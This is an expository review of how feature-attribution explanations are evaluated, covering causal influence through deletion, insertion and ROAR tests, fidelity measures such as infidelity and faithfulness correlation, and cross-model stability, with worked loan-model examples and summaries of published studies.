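# Measuring the quality of feature-attribution explanations: causal influence, fidelity and stability across models

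## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and what can be asked of one?

A feature-attribution explanation gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation might attribute most of the decision to the applicant's debts and a little to a short credit history. Researchers devised these methods because modern models, especially deep neural networks, have thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a model made a decision just by reading them. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe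 the factors the lender scored.

A model can be written as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as a price or the probability of a class. A local attribution explains the prediction for one input $x$ with a vector of $d$ scores, one for each feature. A global attribution scores the features for the model as a whole. SAGE, for instance, divides the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among the features. Local and global scores can differ widely. A past bankruptcy may decide one loan application but have a very low global score, because few applicants have one.

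### How the scores arise

The simplest methods compute the gradient of the output, which gives its derivative with respect to each feature. A large derivative means that a small change to the feature would move the output. But the derivative only describes how the output behaves near $x$, so it can be close to zero for a feature that mattered a great deal if the output has already levelled off.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by looking further afield. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, moves in a straight line to $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

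$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. Because LIME generates the copies at random, two runs can give different scores.

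SHAP borrows from game theory. Imagine that the features enter one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ comes in. The average of that change over all orders is the feature's Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the full set of features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The exact sum runs over every subset, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard it as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Practical versions approximate it or exploit the structure of one kind of model.

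The analyst has to choose what "present" and "absent" mean. A model has no built-in way to turn a feature off, so the analyst must replace its value with another, such as zero, the mean of the training data, values from randomly drawn training examples, or a blurred patch of an image. Sarpong and Commey use a small example to show that this choice can change the attributions. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and explain the output at $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Neither result is a mistake, even though the model and prediction are the same, because each divides up the change in output from a different baseline.

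### Three questions

We can ask three questions about such a vector of scores: whether altering the features it identifies as important changes the model's output (causal influence), whether it describes this model correctly (fidelity, which many authors call "faithfulness"), and whether another model trained on the same task would get the same explanation (cross-model stability). "Causal" refers here to the model alone. If a model's output rises when an analyst types in a higher income, that does not show that a pay rise would make anyone more likely to repay.

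An explanation can do well on causal influence but poorly on fidelity, and accurate explanations canEdiffer between models that make the same predictions. As an artificial example, suppose a lender's model is $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$ on a common scale. For the applicant $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, the correct scores are $(3, 1)$. An explanation of $(10, 1)$ also ranks income first. Setting income to zero lowers the output by 3 in either case, so the two explanations tie on influence. But $(10, 1)$ implies a fall of 10, so it describes the model poorly. Suppose a second model is $g = x_1 + 3x_2$. If income and savings are equal for every applicant in the data, $f$ and $g$ make the same predictions for all of them, but the correct scores for $g$ are $(1, 3)$. The scores $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ are each accurate for their own model, but they disagree about which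 feature matters most.

### Why there is no answer key

Anyone can check the scores in that example against the formula, but nobody can do this for a trained network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI*, a large review of evaluation methods, that a correct explanation to compare with would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was meant to supply. Human judgement can't replace that comparison, because when a heat map highlights an odd part of an image, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

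Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be true. It can identify the features that produce the label in the world, or the features that drive the model, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. If a network recognises pneumonia by the hospital's stamp on the X-ray, an explanation that highlights the stamp is true in the second sense but not the first. Work on explanation quality mostly concerns the second sense. The features that drive a model are hard to identify with natural data, because removing a feature means replacing it with something, and the resulting input may be unlike any the model has seen.

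Synthetic data are the exception. The FunnyBirds dataset consists of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts, so a researcher can remove the wings cleanly and record the change in the model's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used attribution methods. However, they define the true importance of a part as the output with the part minus the output without it, which is itself a measurement of influence. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with zero as the replacement value, this rule gives each feature a score of 1, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give ½. So even someone who knows the model completely still has to choose a definition of importance. Synthetic results also may not generalize. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues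 (2019) could generate images with known explanations only for very simple models, and reported that the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

### Lists of properties, and words that move

Researchers have no known correct explanations to compare against, so they measure properties that a good explanation should have, according to *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025). Many later lists of such properties draw on a 2018 book chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec. Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning sets out the chapter's nine properties of individual explanations in a section called *Properties of Explanations*. Fidelity is how well the explanation approximates the model's predictions. Consistency is how similar the explanations are for two models that learned the same task and make similar predictions. Stability is how similar one fixed model's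 explanations are for similar inputs, and randomness in the explanation method can also lower it. This early list therefore included comparison across models but had no separate entry for causal influence. Molnar calls consistency "somewhat tricky" because two models may reach the same predictions through different features, in which case their explanations should differ.

Carvalho and colleagues adopted the scheme in 2019. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed only three criteria: low sensitivity (nearby inputs with the same output should have similar explanations), high faithfulness, and low complexity (the scores should concentrate on few features). None of these compares two models. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the scores of a group of features and the change in output when that group is set to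 its baseline values, so their definition of fidelity relies on influence. Dembinsky and colleagues, who sorted the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups, considered agreement across models but left it out of their definition of consistency because of the same problem that had troubled Molnar.

The vocabulary has never settled. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that one paper's robustness is another's stability, or even another's fidelity. "Stability" alone covers at least three properties:

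| Property | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input stability | the input, slightly | model and method | robustness, low sensitivity, continuity |
| Low estimator noise | the random draws inside the method | model and input | consistency, determinism |
| Cross-model stability | the model | input, task and method | consistency, reliability |

The first sense is probably the most common; *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls it "attributional robustness". *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses "stability" for the second. It runs a method repeatedly, estimates the distribution of each feature's scores, and treats a ranking as more reliable when those distributions overlap less. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review, uses "stability" in two ways within a page. It equates stability with resistance to small changes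 in the input, then describes a rumour-detection study that measured it across cross-validation folds, which means across models fitted to different portions of the data. The meaning of "consistency" varies even more. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), it is the similarity of SHAP scores between different inputs that share a label.

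Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, study something close to the third sense, the change in a network's heat maps over the course of fine-tuning. They trained three image networks on chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all three networks classified correctly both times. With the attribution method LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.78 against 0.70). With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed (0.64 against 0.69). A stability figure is therefore little evidence about a network unless the attribution method is also reported.

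### Validity and reliability

Two terms from psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, are useful here. A measurement is valid if it captures the quantity it is supposed to capture, and reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated under similar conditions. Tomsett and colleagues note that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability is not enough. For example, bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are reliable but not valid.

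Fidelity is a matter of validity. Estimator noise is clearly a reliability problem, because the same method applied twice to the same model and input gives different results. Cross-model stability is harder to classify, but Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) count it as reliability in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. For each task, they fine-tuned one speech network with nine different random seeds and measured what fraction of the top-scoring 20% of features each pair of the resulting models shared. At full time resolution, the shared fraction was below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input type.

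Shen and colleagues can read this disagreement as unreliability only if models fine-tuned from the same starting point, with near-perfect accuracy, rely on comparable features, an assumption they state openly. If the nine models rely on different features, their explanations should differ. Shen and colleagues themselves suggest that models which identify a speaker's gender or identity may draw on redundant clues scattered over the whole utterance, in which case some of the disagreement could be accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. Whether that counts against the explanations depends on what goes on inside the models, which accuracy does not reveal.

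### Influence as a kind of fidelity

Many researchers would not separate influence from fidelity. For Tomsett and colleagues, a method has high fidelity when it gives high scores to features whose removal greatly reduces the model's confidence. Similarly, in the online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, changes in output when the features named in an explanation are altered count as evidence of its correctness and completeness, which Dembinsky and colleagues combine as fidelity.

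Shanklin and colleagues kept faithfulness as a single heading but sorted eight published criteria for it into three groups. Under correspondence, the scores should predict or track observed changes in the output. Under dependence, disturbing the named features should change the output. Under retained support, the output should persist when only the named features remain, or when the others change. They also took one well-known criterion from each group and proved that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

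They argue that "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete requirement. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice for it, and the intended use has to determine which. This is a good argument against looking for a single correct metric, but a weaker one for treating influence and fidelity as one property, because the distinction between dependence and correspondence is nearly the same as the one between influence and fidelity. For the lender's model, the scores $(3, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$ do equally well on dependence but differ on correspondence. Constructed cases like this prove only that the two can diverge, and the case for measuring them separately rests on how often they do so for real models.

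## How is an explanation's causal influence on the output measured?

To measure causal influence, an analyst usually alters the features with the highest attribution scores, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Versions of this test differ in how many features the analyst alters at once, what replaces them, and how large a change must be to count.

### Deletion and insertion

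Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the best-known version in *RISE* to evaluate explanations of image classifiers without human judges. Researchers often compared heat maps with hand-drawn boxes around the object, but this penalises a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the background.

In the deletion test, the analyst replaces the pixels with a baseline value a few at a time, highest-scored first, and runs the model after each step until no original pixels remain. The analyst then plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels replaced. If the explanation ranks the influential pixels first, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from an image made only of baseline values and restores the original pixels, highest-scored first. Here the curve should rise early, so a large area indicates a good explanation.

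Let $u_1, \dots, u_d$ be the features from the highest score to the lowest, and let $\Pi(x, S)$ be the input $x$ with baseline values in place of the features in $S$. With one feature per step, the two areas come down to sums of outputs:

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \{u_1, \dots, u_i\})\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \{u_{i+1}, \dots, u_d\})\big).$$

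Suppose a lender's model is $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are income, savings and length of credit history. The baseline is zero, and the applicant is $(1, 1, 1)$, so the output is 1.

| Order of removal | Output after one, two and three removals | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, history | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
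| Average over all six orders | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| History, savings, income | 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, which is why other measures, such as infidelity, also check the sizes.

The two tests can rank heat maps differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out a few small regions sharply, while insertion favours more diffuse maps, because these also add secondary evidence early. Some researchers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. In the lender's example, the difference is 1.6 for the correct order and 0.4 for its reverse. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the tests from classifiers to models that predict a quantity.

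### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text often use a shorter procedure from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets. An explanation selects a set of words $R$, and the analyst runs the model once without those words and once with nothing else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R).$$

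High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when the words in $R$ are removed. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the model keeps its confidence when only those words remain. If an explanation gives every word a score, the analyst has to decide how many words go into $R$. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

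For the lender's model with $R$ = income, both values are 0.5. In a purely additive model with a zero baseline, they always add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, so the second adds no information. When features interact, the two values need not add up to this total. Let $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Removing $x_1$ takes the output from 1 to 0, so $x_1$ is necessary and has the best possible comprehensiveness. But keeping only $x_1$ also gives 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency. If the output is instead the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, removing $x_1$ changes nothing and keeping it alone preserves the output, so $x_1$ is sufficient but not necessary.

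### Random features as a control

A raw drop in the output means little by itself, because some models lose confidence whatever an analyst removes, and removing half of a text changes most classifiers' outputs. It is more informative when compared with the drop from removing the same number of features at random. In the lender's example, removing income lowers the output by 0.5, but removing a randomly chosen feature lowers it by a third on average.

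DeYoung and colleagues ran this control on every dataset, averaging over ten random rankings. On FEVER, where a model checks a claim against source texts, they ranked the words by the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of computation. This ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for random scores, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. On the same model, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014. By these measures, the attention weights explained almost nothing, but without the random scores a reader might have taken them for a weak explanation.

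How much the gap varies between inputs also matters. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) computes the gap between the attribution-ordered and random-ordered curves for each of 30 sales series, then uses a t-test to check whether the mean gap differs from zero. The attribution order beat random order on both tests. Insertion had the larger mean gap but weaker statistical evidence, because its gaps varied far more between series.

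Beating a random order is a weak test, though, because even an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, will tend to find objects in a photograph. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used an edge detector as a second control. If an attribution method can't beat the edge detector, the test gives little evidence that the method describes the model.

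### The sense in which the measure is causal

Petsiuk and colleagues called deletion and insertion "causal metrics", which is accurate if "causal" applies only to the model. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this precise by treating an applicant's true income and the income entered into the model as separate variables. The analyst changes only the entered income.

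They write this with Judea Pearl's do-operator, which marks a variable that someone sets rather than merely observes. If an analyst sets the features in a group $T$ to the values $x_T$ and lets the remaining features $X_{\bar{T}}$ vary as they usually do, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})].$$

The average on the right runs over the remaining features across the whole dataset, not just the cases where the features in $T$ equal $x_T$. Janzing and colleagues show why this matters with a small example. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal in the data. Suppose an analyst explains the output at $(1, 1)$ by fixing $x_2 = 1$ and filling in $x_1$ from the cases where $x_2 = 1$. All of these have $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1, and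 $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst fills in $x_1$ from the whole dataset, the expected output stays at ½ and $x_2$ correctly gets a Shapley value of 0.

A deletion test is the same kind of intervention, but it uses a fixed baseline where the formula uses an average. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation when attribution is used in high-stakes settings, because a claim about the world requires assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state them.

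### Inputs unlike the training data

Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can produce an input that never occurs in the data, such as $(1, 0)$ in the example above. A trained network will return some number for such an input, but nothing in its training determined what that number should be. The output may therefore fall because the missing features mattered, or because the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

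Hooker and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar images can distort tests that remove pixels. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed more because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on than because they lacked information.

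Petsiuk and colleagues had already noticed a milder form of the problem. If an analyst restores an oval patch of pixels to a plain grey canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

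Another approach is to fill in the missing pixels more carefully. The ROAD test (Remove and Debias) estimates each one from the rest of the image and adds some noise, and it needs no retraining. *Smaller is Better* (2025) prefers ROAD to deletion and insertion on the grounds that it avoids the shift in distribution. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps in both ROAD and the retraining test named in its title.

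Researchers can also change the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes Counterfactual Training, which trains the network on inputs with missing features so that such inputs are no longer out of distribution. This limits the effect of arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, but isn't guaranteed to remove it. The method only helps people who can still train the model. An auditor who retrained a finished model would be explaining a different one.

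### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They computed an explanation for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scored pixels with the mean colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks each time. If accuracy fell sharply, the explanation had found important pixels. Testing 18 attribution methods and controls on three datasets required 540 altered datasets.

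In ROAR's experiments, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than random scores. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, clearly beat random scores. ROAR became an influential benchmark, and these findings are probably the best-known evidence against gradient-based explanations.

But ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose income and savings are equal for every applicant and a lender's model uses only income. A correct explanation attributes the model's output entirely to income. A model retrained without income will use savings instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as worthless. ROAR measures whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, but the original model may never have used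 that information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both points. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for an explanation, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundant features because accuracy will drop suddenly once all of them are gone. That seems right about falls, but it doesn't help interpret a result in which accuracy stays the same.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found a second source of distortion, which they call the Sign issue. Attribution scores can be negative, and removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with negative scores in place. For example, a classifier may have to tell wolves from huskies in images where snow appears with both but suggests a wolf more strongly. ROAR removes the snow from wolf images, where its score is high, but leaves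 it in husky images, where its score is negative. Snow then appears only with huskies, so a retrained network can identify a husky by the snow alone. Cai and colleagues proved that the removal must increase the information such a shared feature carries about the class.

A reversed version of the test keeps the top-ranked features, removes everything else, and retrains the model. A good explanation should then leave accuracy high. Because retraining is slow, two other versions fine-tune the original network instead. The first fine-tunes the whole network, and the second, KAFT-C, fine-tunes only the final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, KAFT-C ran about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model being explained, since most of that model is unchanged.

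On three small image datasets, Cai and colleagues reproduced the ROAR result that gradient methods do worse than random. When they kept the top features instead of removing them, integrated gradients did best on all three datasets, under full retraining and both kinds of fine-tuning. They then ran KAFT-C on two ImageNet classifiers. Methods that use an explicit baseline generally did best with ResNet50, but integrated gradients was nearly indistinguishable from random with SwinT, a transformer. They suggest two causes, one of which is cancellation along the straight path from the baseline. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns zero to both features even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path restored the method's performance.

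The wolf-and-husky mechanism is a strong objection to ROAR because it doesn't depend on which explanation anyone prefers. The evidence for the replacement test is weaker. Cai and colleagues support it partly by noting that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory predicts, but when integrated gradients failed on SwinT, they blamed integrated gradients rather than the test. Someone who doubted the theory could interpret the same results differently. The test also removed features using the same baseline that integrated gradients used to compute its scores, which may have given integrated gradients an advantage.

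### The choice of baseline

This last worry also applies to deletion and insertion. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested it by computing deletion scores with different baselines for more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet and over 2,000 images. Some baselines added noise to the pixels or replaced them with a single value, such as zero or the mean. Others used local averages, shuffled nearby pixels, or kept only part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed drastically with the baseline, and someone who wanted a particular method to rank first could often have found a baseline that put it there.

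The choice of baseline can change the best deletion order even in a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 4)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 4, so the best order starts with $x_2$. If each feature is instead lowered by half a unit, the output falls by 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the best order starts with $x_1$. Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. With a zero baseline, the best order follows weight times value, $w_i x_i$, which is the order that integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE produce. When the baseline adds random noise, they conclude that the best order follows the weights $w_i$ alone, as the plain gradient does.

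Their noise result needs a correction, however. They draw the noise from between 0 and 1, so on average it raises a feature's value, and raising a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Altering the features with the largest weights first therefore gives the worst deletion score. Noise between −1 and 0 would give the result they state. Their main point still holds, because in both cases the best order depends only on the weights, not on the feature values, which matter under a zero baseline.

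Across 14,000 explanations and 11 baselines, insertion's rankings changed much less than deletion's, but Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to the out-of-distribution problem. Insertion starts from an image with no real content, so the methods that score best are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, whichever baseline the analyst chose. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. *Making Sense of Dependence* had already preferred deletion for this reason. Subtracting one area from the other produced a score as unstable as its parts in Picard and colleagues' tests with ten baselines.

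Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information while keeping the image similar to the network's training images. None of the existing baselines they tested did both, and those that removed more information produced images less like the training images. Even a plain grey or black square can affect a network's prediction. When Picard and colleagues fed in images made entirely of baseline values, the network confidently predicted a class for most of them. Filling the gap with a realistic generated background can fail by restoring the feature that was removed, as when a classifier recognises a husky by the snow and the generator replaces that snow with more snow.

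They therefore construct a baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations just before its final layer to zero. This balanced the two aims better than the existing baselines did. The search may not find the best such image, and scores are harder to compare between networks because each network has its own baseline. Cai and colleagues instead hold that the test should use the baseline from which the explanation was computed, because the scores only have meaning relative to it. This is fair to each explanation separately, but two methods with different baselines are no longer tested in the same way.

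*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) suggests that the problem extends to comparisons between kinds of network. Jia and colleagues trained four networks to recognise defects on maps of semiconductor wafers and paired each with an attribution method suited to its design. With zero as the baseline, a vision transformer explained by attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, had a deletion area of 0.211. The other three networks, explained by Grad-CAM, had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. The ordering reversed with a blurred baseline. RISE brought the area down to about 0.1 for all four networks, which is not very surprising because it computes its scores by masking pixels and recording the output, much as the deletion test does. Jia and colleagues conclude that a score applies only to a particular combination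 of model, attribution method and replacement value, and that anyone who reports it should state all three.

### How much of the input remains

Results can also be distorted when different explanations lead the analyst to remove different amounts of the input. Deletion and insertion avoid this by testing every amount, from nothing to everything. The distortion does affect "soft" tests for language models, which were designed to avoid the unnatural inputs that come from deleting whole blocks of words. These tests treat each word's score as a probability. To measure sufficiency, they keep a word with score 0.9 nine times out of ten and otherwise blank out its internal representation. Scores of $(0.9, 0.8, 0.7)$ therefore keep 2.4 words on average, while $(0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ keep 0.6, even though the two explanations rank the words identically.

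Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, checked how much the number of words kept mattered, using IMDb film reviews and a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and a method called Value Zeroing kept 8. On the soft sufficiency test, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

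Their remedy is to fix the expected share of words kept, $\pi$, before comparing anything. They raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ the score of word $i$. The ranking stays the same, and all explanations now keep equally many words on average. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

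With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in the study. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model, and beat two and tied with a third on the other. Grad-ELLM came first on both, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that they designed it to produce the kind of evenly calibrated scores that their test measures. Most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attribution methods ranked the wrong words highest.

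## How is fidelity measured, and does it differ from influence?

Most fidelity tests treat an explanation's scores as predictions about the model. If income has a score of 3, setting income to its baseline value should lower the output by 3, and an analyst can check whether it does. A deletion test, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores.

### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built this check into a measure called infidelity. The analyst subtracts an amount $I_i$ from each feature, drawing the vector $I$ at random from a distribution chosen beforehand. The scores $\phi$ predict that the output will fall by $I^\top\phi = \sum_i I_i\phi_i$. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this prediction and the fall that the analyst observes:

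$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose the analyst takes the lender's model $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ and sets one feature to zero, choosing either with equal probability. The scores $(3, 1)$ have an infidelity of 0. The scores $(10, 1)$ overstate the effect of income by 7, so their infidelity is $7^2/2 = 24.5$.

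The formula multiplies each score by the size of the alteration, so the scores must be slopes, meaning changes in output per unit of change in the feature. Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients instead give contributions, which already include the feature's distance from the baseline. The two coincide in the example because every feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. At $(2, 1)$, the slopes are still $(3, 1)$ but the contributions are $(6, 1)$. With contributions as the scores, the formula would predict that setting income to zero lowers the output by 12, when the true fall is 6. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise comparing explanations of each kind separately, and describe how to adapt the measure to contributions.

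Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, works with contributions directly. For random groups $S$ of a fixed size $n$, it correlates the summed scores with the observed falls:

$$\mu_F = \underset{|S| = n}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\Big).$$

Doubling all the scores doesn't change the correlation. Neither does adding the same amount to each score, because every group has the same number of features. The table shows this for the lender's three-feature model, $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, when the analyst removes one feature at a time.

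| Scores | Deletion area (low is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, correct | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1.0, 0.6, 0.4)$, doubled | 0.7 | 1 | 0.127 |
| $(0.8, 0.6, 0.5)$, with 0.3 added to each | 0.7 | 1 | 0.090 |
| $(0.9, 0.06, 0.04)$, income exaggerated | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.081 |

All four explanations tie on deletion. Of the three wrong ones, the last has the worst correlation but the best infidelity, so the two fidelity measures disagree even for a model this simple. The third row is perhaps the most troubling for the correlation, because that explanation would give a score of 0.3 to a feature the model ignores without lowering the correlation.

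Infidelity also depends on which alterations the analyst chooses. Minimising it amounts to a least-squares regression of the output changes on the alterations, and when the matrix below is invertible, the best explanation is

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

Yeh and colleagues show that several established methods are solutions to this problem for different kinds of alteration. Changing one feature at a time by a tiny amount gives the gradient. Removing one whole feature at a time gives occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the output falls when only that feature is missing. Removing random groups of features, with weights that favour very small and very large groups, gives the Shapley value.

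A reported infidelity means little without the distribution of alterations used to compute it. For the model $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. If the analyst removes one feature at a time, the scores $(1, 1)$ have an infidelity of 0 and $(½, ½)$ an infidelity of ¼. If the analyst always removes both, $(½, ½)$ has an infidelity of 0, while $(1, 1)$ predicts a fall of 2 and has an infidelity of 1.

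### Rebuilding the model's predictions

Another test of fidelity is whether someone can predict the model's outputs from the explanation. Researchers have run this test with human subjects, but Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, replace the people with a fixed rule. They compute attributions for many training examples, plot each feature's attributions against its values, and average the points within 20 bins to get a curve. To predict the output for a new input, they read each feature's curve at that input's value and add the readings to a constant. They compare these predictions with the model's outputs on held-out data using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average output, and negative for anything worse.

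They fit only the constant. Earlier researchers trained a student model on explanations and measured how much its accuracy improved, but a powerful student can learn things from the data that aren't in the explanations.

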